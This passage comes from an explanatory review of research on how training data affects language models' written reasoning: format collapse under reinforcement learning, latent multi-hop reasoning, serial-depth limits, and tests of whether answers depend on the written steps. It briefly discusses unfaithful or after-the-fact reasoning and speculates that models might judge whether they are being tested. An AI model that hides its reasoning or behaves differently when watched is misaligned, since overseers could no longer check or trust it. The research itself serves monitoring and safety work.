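Because reinforcement learning works on a model's own responses, the habits left by pretraining determine what it can choose from. To study this, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models from scratch on known data. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all the mixtures contained mathematical web pages and mathematical code, and to these the researchers added different amounts of three sets of problems with solutions:

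- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems. Each solution is a short Python function with a fixed name. For the pen problem, it would set the number of boxes to 3, multiply by 14, subtract 17 and return the result.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems. Its solutions also contain code, which sits between special tags and usually comes with a sentence stating the answer.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in ordinary language and mathematical notation.

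The researchers counted how often a model used each format by looking for the function name or the tags, and they classed everything else as natural language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. When a model wrote code, a program ran it to get the answer.

### Collapse onto one format

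A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three datasets, at first used all three formats. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch.

The model also lost some variety. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, at least one was correct slightly less often at the end of training than before. The most common answer was correct more often, by about 5 percentage points.

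Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the researchers made this penalty ten times stronger, the model still wrote some solutions in natural language and reached about the same accuracy. Removing the penalty made little difference. The collapse into one format was therefore not necessary for the gain in accuracy, and a developer who wants to keep several formats can strengthen the penalty.

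Reinforcement learning can make a model write mostly in a format that was not its most common one at the start. In one run, the pretraining data included one copy of TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Within an epoch, almost all its solutions were in TinyGSM's format.

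A minority format can become the most common by being correct more often, as written steps did in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiment. If TinyGSM solutions were correct twice as often as the others, two rounds of training only on correct responses would change the ratio of TinyGSM solutions to the others from 28 to 62 into 112 to 62. Zhao and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, but it also makes successful responses more likely, and in most of their runs the format with the highest initial accuracy became the most common.

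Including OpenMathInstruct1 eight times instead of four in the pretraining data reversed the result. The model started reinforcement learning with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but it ended up writing almost only OpenMathInstruct1 solutions. Its final accuracy was lower than in the other run, after a further decline near the end of training. The researchers call this a failure of reinforcement learning. Training with another algorithm, GRPO, instead of PPO led to the same dominant format in both cases.

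Neither a format's share of the training data nor the model's initial use of it predicts these outcomes. With four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, that dataset supplied about 37% of the problems from the two datasets, yet before reinforcement learning the model wrote 62% of its solutions in that dataset's format. With eight passes, the dataset's share rose to about 54%, but the model's initial behaviour hardly changed. The extra passes must have changed the model in some way that did not show up in the format counts, and reinforcement learning then amplified the difference.

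### Larger models and finer habits

Model size also changed the outcome. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same three datasets as the smaller one, moved towards natural language during reinforcement learning, even though this was its least common format at the start and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, whereas a small one relies on simple, predictable code. This may explain why natural language worked better in the long run, but not why reinforcement learning moved the model towards it when TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at first. When the data included TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 but no OpenMathInstruct2, the larger model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

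Reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits within a single format. The researchers pretrained one small model on TinyGSM alone. During reinforcement learning, it became more consistent in details such as copying the question into the top of the function, leaving out comments and using one kind of quotation mark. The reward depended only on the answer, not on these details, which probably became more common because they tended to occur in correct solutions.

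Small models also reached higher accuracy after reinforcement learning as the number of passes over TinyGSM in pretraining rose from one to eight, and the model with the most TinyGSM data gained the most from reinforcement learning. For the larger models, pretraining had a greater effect than reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a harder test than the one they trained for. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a model pretrained on TinyGSM from 4.8% to 9.6%. A model that had also seen OpenMathInstruct2 scored 33.4% before reinforcement learning and 43.6% after it.

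The training algorithm affects how completely a format takes over. In expert iteration, the researchers collected a model's correct solutions, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them, and repeated the process. This produced only a mild shift towards one format and smaller gains in accuracy. They think the shift was slower because each round restarted from the original model.

All three datasets show steps rather than bare answers, although TinyGSM leaves the arithmetic to the program that runs the code. The models could therefore write out a solution in different ways, but had little training in giving only the answer. *Echo Chamber* shows how training data influences the form of written reasoning after reinforcement learning, but not how it influences whether a model reasons in writing at all. In the parity experiment, which did include bare answers, reinforcement learning made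 written steps more common.

### When the model may skip the steps

Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-Reasoner*, let models that handle both images and text either answer each question directly or call a "thinking tool", a further prompt to reason before answering. They warn that ordinary reinforcement learning can push a model towards always thinking or never thinking, because a temporary advantage for one mode makes the model use it more often and leaves fewer examples of the other.

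They adjusted the reward in two ways to prevent this. The first lowers the reward for responses in the overused mode in the next batch if the less accurate mode becomes too common or either mode nearly disappears. The second has the model try each question several times in both modes, then favours thinking where it clearly helps and direct answers where they are reliable and thinking does worse.

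For comparison, they trained versions that always or never used the tool. The table gives the average score on 11 tasks and how often each model chose to think:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 70.7 (100%) | 71.9 (100%) |
| Never think | 65.0 (0%) | 65.8 (0%) |
| Batch adjustment only | 70.8 (86%) | 72.0 (30%) |
| Both adjustments | 71.6 (52%) | 72.2 (38%) |

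Adding the adjustment for individual questions cut the smaller model's use of thinking from 86% to 52% without lowering its average score, so much of that thinking had been unnecessary. How much thinking helped depended on the subject. On questions about charts and documents, the smaller model scored about 91.5 whether it always thought or never did. On mathematics, it scored 71.9 when it always thought and 43.4 when it never did. With both adjustments it scored 67.2 on mathematics, so it had probably learned to skip the steps on some problems where it needed them.

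## What a model learns to do without writing its steps

When training text gives answers without the steps, a model can learn to produce those answers either by memorizing them or by computing them internally. More of this text could therefore improve the model's internal reasoning or only lead it to memorize more answers. Researchers distinguish the two by testing models on combinations of facts that never appeared together in training.

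### Two-hop questions

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The question doesn't name Lennon, who is the bridge between the two hops. To answer immediately, a model has to identify Lennon and use that to identify Ono before it produces its first token.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested 19 models on questions like this. Even when a model could recall both facts, it often failed to combine them without writing steps. The successes are hard to interpret because the training data may have stated directly that the singer of *Imagine* married Yoko Ono. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem.

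### How many composed facts it takes

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. A single fact resembles "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also contained composed facts, like "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which leave out the bridge (here, Michelle) and so are very short pieces of answer-only text. The researchers varied the ratio of composed to single facts and tested the models on composed facts held out of training.

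With 7.2 composed facts for each single fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps of training. By then, its accuracy on new combinations had not exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy kept rising as training continued and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio at 9 did not change how far the improvement lagged behind the fitting.

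At these ratios, a very high share of the training text is answer-only. Composed facts made up about 87% of the distinct facts in training at a ratio of 7.2, and about 94% at 18. At a ratio of 18, the training data contained roughly 95% of all the combinations the model could have formed from the single facts, so it had few left to infer. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives approximate thresholds of 3.6 for slow generalization and 18 for fast, and notes that they depend on the architecture.

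The ratio matters because it determines which solution requires storing fewer facts. Suppose there are N single facts and φ composed facts for each. A network that memorizes everything stores (1 + φ)N facts, which is 8.2N at a ratio of 7.2 and 19N at a ratio of 18. By swapping internal states between inputs, Wang and colleagues found that the model eventually looked up the first hop in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. This requires two copies of some single facts, but at most 2N facts in total. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the solution that stores fewer facts. A stronger penalty made the model switch to that solution sooner.

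The researchers kept 5% of the single facts out of all composed facts. The model never learned to combine these, even after 2 million training steps, because nothing in training had required a second copy of them in the upper layers. It had no such trouble with comparisons, like which of two people is older, because it could look up both ages at the same time in the same layers.

A variant that shares parameters across layers did somewhat better on the excluded facts. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested a parameter-sharing transformer on new facts and concluded that the learned ability may not transfer as well as expected.

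### Leaving out the bridge in pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, compared text with and without the intermediate step more directly. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For half of the people, they also added sentences that combined two facts, and these sentences made up 70% of each training batch. Some left out the intermediate step, the name of the friend or enemy, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." Others included it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."

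The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the people in the composed sentences. The table shows how often the models correctly answered such questions about the remaining quarter, without writing steps:

| Composed sentences in pretraining | GPT-2 architecture | Llama-style architecture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| Bridge left out | 54% | 69% |
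| Bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Half of each | 68% | 58% |

Training on text that named the bridge didn't improve direct answers. This fits the difference between the two losses, since the model learned to predict "Ashford" when "Delia Crane" was already in the preceding text. Karmim and colleagues didn't let the models write the friend's name before answering, so the experiment doesn't measure how much this text would have helped written reasoning.

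In the other result, models trained on answer-only text may have remembered the answers instead of reasoning internally. The researchers held back questions about the test group only from fine-tuning, so the pretraining text could already have stated the composed facts. In a version with facts written as database-style triples, accuracy was 71% overall but only 51% on questions where the model got both single facts right. A model that was combining the facts should have done better when it knew both. For people who appeared in no composed sentences, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every version. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general method. They also tested only one proportion of composed text, so their results don't show how the effect changes with that proportion.

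### Adding facts in fine-tuning

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models on new facts. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question that combines them, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers then asked the models two-hop questions about those chains.

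All four models tested, including GPT-4o, answered well when they wrote steps but no better than chance when they didn't, even though about 20% of the training examples were direct answers to two-hop questions. In another test, with Llama 3 8B, removing the examples with steps made the model much worse at answering with steps and left its direct answers at chance.

The ratio of composed facts to single facts may explain why direct examples didn't help here. Each of the 450 chains had one composed fact for every two single facts, a ratio of 0.5, far below the ratios at which Wang and colleagues' models generalized. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may have been too low to push the models to learn two-hop reasoning.

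The models could combine new facts in some conditions. Their direct answers were more accurate than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, but accuracy fell to chance when facts from ten other chains separated the two. Models also answered some questions directly when only the first fact was new. For example, researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model could have learned who created Scala in pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, it knew the second fact about 65% of the time and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It couldn't have memorized these answers, so they are good evidence that it reasoned internally.

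*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traces the failures to how fine-tuning stores a new fact. If a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it can answer "Japan" when asked for the person's country. But when it is asked for the head of state of the person's country, its internal state at the word "country" still resembles the old country more often than Japan. Replacing that state with the original model's state at the word "Japan" largely restored the model's ability to get from the country to its head of state.

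Training on more reasoning questions did not fix this. On 213 two-hop questions for each of three models, plain fine-tuning gave 30% accuracy, and a method that added practice questions written by another model gave 27% to 34%. Shi instead added a loss term that pushed the model's internal state towards the new country, using no two-hop examples. This raised accuracy to 62% to 71%, above the 51% to 54% that the original models achieved on the same chains with facts from pretraining. In this setting, where and how the model stored the fact mattered more than whether the training text looked like reasoning.

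### Whether practice with steps carries over

Worked-out text could also help a model answer directly, by teaching it a method that it can later use without writing the steps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on questions that need a single operation on a remembered fact, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The only written step is the month, as in "October. Yes."

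They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented biographies until it could recall birth dates and university majors almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people, either with direct answers only or with the step included in half of the examples. A special token told the model whether to write the step. Here is the accuracy on new people after training on questions about 50,000 others:

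| Question | Guessing | Direct answers only in training | Steps in half of training, tested without | Steps in half of training, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's score, modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Whose major has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |

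(Each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary score from 0 to 99.) Replacing half of the answer-only examples with worked-out ones made direct answers slightly more accurate here, by one to three points, even though the model had about half as many of them to learn from. It also made the model far more accurate when it wrote the step.

More answer-only examples helped with the easiest question. Accuracy at classifying whether a month is even rose from 75.9% with 10,000 people in training to 95.3% with 50,000, although there are only 12 months to classify. For comparing majors, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model did barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million training examples.

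On some logic puzzles, training with written steps seems to improve direct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied latent reasoning models, which feed an internal state back into the network where an ordinary model would write a token. On a dataset called ProsQA, a small model trained only on direct answers scored 76%, while one trained to replace written steps with internal states scored 98%. They then trained models that could each answer in three ways (directly, with written steps or with internal states), so that the three could be compared on the same training data. On two logic datasets, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of answers that used internal states. Training on written steps probably explains most of the improvement, since the extra computation from internal states added almost nothing.

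The two studies differ in where the model gets its facts. In the logic puzzles, the prompt contains every fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model had to retrieve facts from its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that models can do many reasoning steps without writing them out when the information is in the prompt.

Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, though. In a later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Each test prompt listed three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to one of them born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within five points of that, and only the largest transformers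 reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining, but all 64 models were trained on the same mixture of data, so the experiment doesn't test this advice.

### Removing the steps gradually

All these experiments used a fixed mixture of training data. Another approach starts with complete solutions and gradually removes the steps during training, much as teachers do with worked examples. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) call this stepwise internalization in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*.

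Their main task was multiplication. To work out 12 × 34, a model first writes 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed to make the sums easier. The full training example therefore contains the steps "8 4 + 0 6 3" before the answer "8 0 4". Once the model has learned to write these, training removes the first token, leaving "4 + 0 6 3". It then removes the next, and so on until the answer directly follows the question. At each stage, the loss is

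−log p(remaining steps, answer | question)

so the model has to do internally whatever the missing tokens used to do for it. Each removal abruptly changes the loss, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore reset the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the parameters, after every removal. They also occasionally removed a few extra tokens early, to prepare the model for the next stage. Removing tokens twice as fast, or starting from the end of the solution, worked less well.

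The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models that wrote every step and models trained only on answers:

| Task and model | Writes all steps | Trained only on answers | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
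| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Without writing its steps, the model kept almost all its accuracy on 9-digit multiplication and answered 11 times as fast. On GSM8K's word problems, Mistral 7B kept about three quarters of its accuracy and Phi-3 kept well under half. GPT-2 Small still needed to write some steps for 11-digit multiplication, but with the others removed it got over 70% right at four times the speed.

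By the end of this process, the model trains on the same kind of text as the model that saw only answers. Yet it gets 99% of the 9-digit problems right, while the answer-only model gets none, so the order of the training data can matter far more than its final composition. The model no longer needs to write steps for these problems (necessity) and has learned not to write them (propensity), which leaves a reader no written reasoning to check.

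Multiplication may be unusually suited to being done without written steps. Balesni and colleagues note that a network can sometimes do parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel, whereas the second hop of a two-hop question can't begin until the first has finished.

### How depth limits internal reasoning

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much it can do without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to quantify that limit. The method breaks the network's computation into simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers or transforms one. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

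Opaque serial depth is the number of operations in the longest chain that must happen in sequence between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so the reported figure is an upper bound calculated from the network's actual operations.

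For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, it is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt barely extends the chain, whereas every written token starts a new one.

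These figures are upper limits, and a trained model may use much less of its depth. They also aren't counts of reasoning steps in the human sense, since a model can take several layers to retrieve one remembered fact. The limits depend on the architecture, while training data affects how much reasoning a model fits into its depth.

Changing the architecture could therefore reduce a model's need to write out its steps, even if the share of worked-out reasoning in its training data stayed the same. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the longest chain of hidden steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. The chain can become much longer still if a model feeds its internal states back in, as latent reasoning models do, and nobody can read those states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding recurrent designs to keep a model's reasoning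 readable.

### How much frontier models do without steps

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. Their 43 benchmarks included mathematics, coding, knowledge and safety-related questions. They used prompts and output restrictions to keep the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

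For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs for each question. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The horizon has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

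An earlier study found that the doubling time was about half as long, 182 days, on software tasks where models can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since GPT-4 to written reasoning. If the no-steps trend continues, they expect a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether it is being tested, but probably not to plan a long deception.

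The researchers had measured human times for only some of the benchmarks. They ran small trials for others and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The trend was similar when they kept only the questions with measured times. Some questions test factual recall, so the horizon partly reflects what models have memorized. However, reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore treat the results as a lower bound on what models could do without visible reasoning. They don't claim that current models hide reasoning.

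The trend doesn't show the effect of training data separately from that of scale, because developers changed model size, the amount and kind of training data, and training methods between GPT-2 and GPT-5.5. The horizon could therefore have risen whether worked-out text helps internal reasoning, hinders it or makes no difference.

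## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model may write out steps before it answers even when it can solve the problem without them. Researchers test whether the answer depends on those steps by changing one and checking whether the answer changes.

In the pen problem, the model might write that three boxes of 14 pens make 42 pens. An experimenter changes 42 to 45 and lets the model continue. If it answers 28, which is 45 − 17, its answer depended on the written number. If it answers 25 without comment, it must have found the number of pens some other way, probably internally. The model might also point out and correct the mistake, or make a new mistake and give some other answer. The experimenter has to count these outcomes separately, because a visible correction doesn't make the steps misleading and a new mistake mostly shows that the model is bad at the task.

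Next-token training doesn't directly reward a model for using its written steps. The loss on worked-out text includes −log p(answer | question, steps), which falls whenever the model predicts the right answer. In a correct solution, the model can do this either by reading the answer from the steps or by working it out internally from the question. Reading is easier, so training probably favours it unless the model has already learned to answer straight from the question. Answer-only text teaches models to do that, so a larger share of it could make answers depend less on the steps. Exploratory working might also make a model less likely to follow an altered step, because it shows mistakes followed by corrections.

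### Early tests on finished models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

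How much the answers depended on the written steps varied widely across question sets. Writing the steps changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On a set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on them more than in any other set except algebra. Accuracy gains alone therefore can't show how much the answers depend on the steps.

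Replacing the steps with dots brought no gain, as Wei and colleagues had also found, and rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested the effect of length by comparing unedited shorter and longer solutions that a model had written to the same question using the same plan. For 13 reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition mathematics problems were no more accurate than the shorter ones.

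Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without written steps. On seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model did so more often than a 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models often reason less faithfully, since a model that can already answer without the steps relies on them less.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found that it can't distinguish a model that works out the answer in advance from a weak model that always picks option A, since both give the same answer with and without steps. To correct for this, they divided the same-answer rate by how often the model, answering without steps, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. A model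 that always picks A then scores 1/1 = 1, while one that always answers correctly scores about 1/0.25 = 4 on four-option questions, because the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time.

After this correction, small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, but the corrected score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before). Some of that relationship is built into the formula, since a model that can answer correctly without its steps gets a high score whether or not it uses them. Bentham and colleagues advise against judging faithfulness by how often answers change. They suggest that a capable model may store in its parameters the same information it would otherwise write down.

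The same-answer rate is therefore better evidence of whether the steps are necessary than of whether they are faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that the two do not always go together. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without steps when they already had a strong belief about the question, but their reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful when their belief was weak.

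Editing a step is a more direct test, but it also has problems. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models often copied a wrong value inserted at the end of their reasoning, although cutting off the end had less effect. An edit near the end may therefore show only that the model copies the last number it sees. The altered text may also be unlike anything the model would write. In a pilot by Wang and Reid, a procedure that compares supplied text with the model's own predictions rejected all 335 of their longer rewrites at the first token.

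### Training with steps or with answers only

Lanham and Bentham worked with finished models, so they couldn't determine how the training text had affected the results. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of 1,000 entities. The models learned every individual fact, such as each person's height. They also trained on questions that combine facts, such as who is the tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe, but these questions were only about 900 of the entities. The test asked the same kinds of question about the other 100.

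For each task, one model learned to write the steps and then the answer, for example the heights 65, 72 and 68 followed by "Bob". Another model with the same architecture learned to give only the answer. This table shows their accuracy on the 100 test entities, after training with 12.6 combined questions for every single fact:

| Task | Trained with steps | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
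| Find the highest or lowest of three | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three | 92% | 18% |
| Sort four | 83% | 4% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

The sorting scores include partial credit for each name in the right position. Three names in random order would score 33% on average, so the answer-only model, which scored 18%, probably often gave names that weren't in the question.

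The result for chains fits the earlier finding that transformers trained on answers alone never learned to combine facts they had seen only separately. Transformers that wrote out the intermediate entity did not have this problem. For comparisons, more answer-only examples nearly closed the gap between answering with and without written steps. With only 3.6 combined questions for each individual fact, the fitted learning curves for finding the highest of three levelled off at 94% with steps and 60% without.

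Models could also write correct steps without reaching the correct answer. In the task with two conditions, one model correctly listed the entities that met each condition every time, but it named the one entity on both lists only 1% of the time.

### A gap that opens and closes

Pengmei and colleagues also measured how often a model reached a correct answer after writing incorrect steps. They took the percentage of questions answered correctly and subtracted the percentage where the steps were also correct. This "unfaithfulness gap" was near zero at the start of training, widened as the models learned to answer, and later closed. Its peak was higher for harder questions.

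On comparison questions, the gap also widened when the training data included more combined examples, all of which showed the steps. Going from 3.6 to 12.6 combined examples per single fact raises the share of distinct examples with worked-out text from about 78% to 93%. This is the closest thing to a result on how the share affects faithfulness, and it goes against the expectation that more worked-out text brings steps and answers closer together. The researchers think the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the steps.

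A model can score higher on the answer alone than on steps and answer together even when it takes its answer from what it wrote. If it writes 64, 72 and 68 instead of 65, 72 and 68, the steps are wrong but still lead to the correct answer, Bob. In sorting, partial credit widens this gap, because a model that writes all the values correctly but puts only one of three names in the right place scores 33% on the answer and 0% on steps and answer together.

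The closing gap is also weak evidence that the answers depend on the steps. On comparison questions, the gap can't exceed the percentage of questions with incorrect steps. Once a model writes correct steps 95% of the time, the gap is at most five points, even if the model ignores everything it wrote. To test for that dependence, the researchers would have had to change a written height and see whether the name in the answer changed.

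For chains of relations, the answer from the model that wrote steps depended on a clear series of internal states in the network's middle and upper layers. For comparison and sorting, the analysis of internal states found no clear pattern in models that wrote steps, so it doesn't settle whether they used what they had written.

Pengmei and colleagues never trained one model on both worked-out and answer-only examples. A model that has seen only worked-out examples has no practice answering a combined question directly. If it had also learned from answer-only examples, it would have another way to reach the answer, and its answers might depend less on the written steps.

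### Swapping boxes

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used edits on a task where every intermediate step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. For example, if the first swap is between boxes 1 and 2, the model should write B, A, C, D.

Xin then replaced one arrangement in the solution with a different one, such as C, A, B, D, and let the model continue. The model counted as following the edit if its remaining steps and answer matched what the remaining swaps would produce from the altered arrangement. Xin separately counted how often the model returned to the true arrangement and how often it produced something else.

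The experiment covered 25 open models, counting pretraining checkpoints and one compressed copy, with 1,800 problems for each. Ten of them came from the Qwen3 family, which offers every size both as a base model, after pretraining only, and as a post-trained model. The table compares how often their own steps were correct up to the point of the edit with how often they followed the edit:

| Parameters | Base: steps correct | Base: followed edit | Post-trained: steps correct | Post-trained: followed edit |
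|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 53% | 38% | 93% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 97% | 93% | 96% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 98% | 93% | 89% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models followed the edits far more often, and the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same trend. Across all 25 models, the correlation between writing correct steps and following edits was 0.99.

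Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their written steps, but the small models' low rates of following edits mostly reflect their weakness at the task. The smallest base model returned to the true arrangement in only 4% of cases and produced some other wrong arrangement in 77%. It may have used the altered arrangement and then made a mistake on a later swap. Xin tried to control for ability by counting only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Larger models still followed edits more often, but this control doesn't rule out mistakes made after the edit. The results for the large models are much clearer, since they followed nearly every edit and almost never silently repaired one.

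When the models had to answer without written steps, even those that were good at the task did no better than chance (about 4%) on problems with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, accuracy rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. Xin uses this to reconcile the results with those of Lanham and colleagues, suggesting that larger models may depend less on written steps for problems they can solve internally and more for problems they can't.

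### What the box task says about training

Lanham and colleagues suggested that models with only pretraining might depend more on their own text than models trained on human ratings, because pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever text comes before. On the box task, base and post-trained Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters differed by less than three percentage points when their own steps had been correct up to the edit. The base and post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models differed widely, but they also differed widely in ability.

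This doesn't rule out an effect of training on dependence. The prompt included three worked examples, which showed every model how to write steps, and the problems mostly required them. Nearly every answer already followed the edit, so training could increase dependence only slightly. Training also couldn't reduce it, because the models had no internal solution to use instead. Post-training might matter more on problems that a model can solve with or without written steps. Xin also turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the results may not apply to its long reasoning traces.

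Xin tried to test the effect of pretraining itself with eight checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. None was good enough at the task to show whether its answers depended on its written steps. The 1-billion-parameter model wrote correct steps less than 2% of the time, however long it had been pretrained. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 3% after 2.9 trillion tokens to 20% in the final release. That release had also been through mid-training with a lot of mathematics, so more tokens or more mathematical text could explain the improvement.

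### Whether tidy solutions teach explanation after the fact

Some training text with worked steps could teach a model to settle on an answer first and explain it afterwards. The clearest case is text that gives the answer before the steps, which trains the model to answer from the question alone and then justify that answer. If a user asks such a model to reason before answering, it could still choose an answer internally and write steps that lead to it.

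Tidy solutions might have a similar effect even though their steps come before the answer. Suppose a textbook asks for the prime factors of 391 and then writes 391 = 17 × 23. The author may have tried 3, 7, 11 and 13 on scrap paper, but the reader sees only the successful attempt. To predict "17", a model has to find the factor internally. If the solution included the failed attempts, the model could do that search in writing.

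A similar problem can arise when developers produce training text by giving a model a question and its answer and having it fill in the reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that this reasoning may merely justify the answer the model was given.

If this hypothesis is right, models trained on more answer-first or tidy text should settle on their answers earlier than equally accurate models trained on exploratory text. They should also be less likely to follow an altered step.

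### How early models settle on an answer

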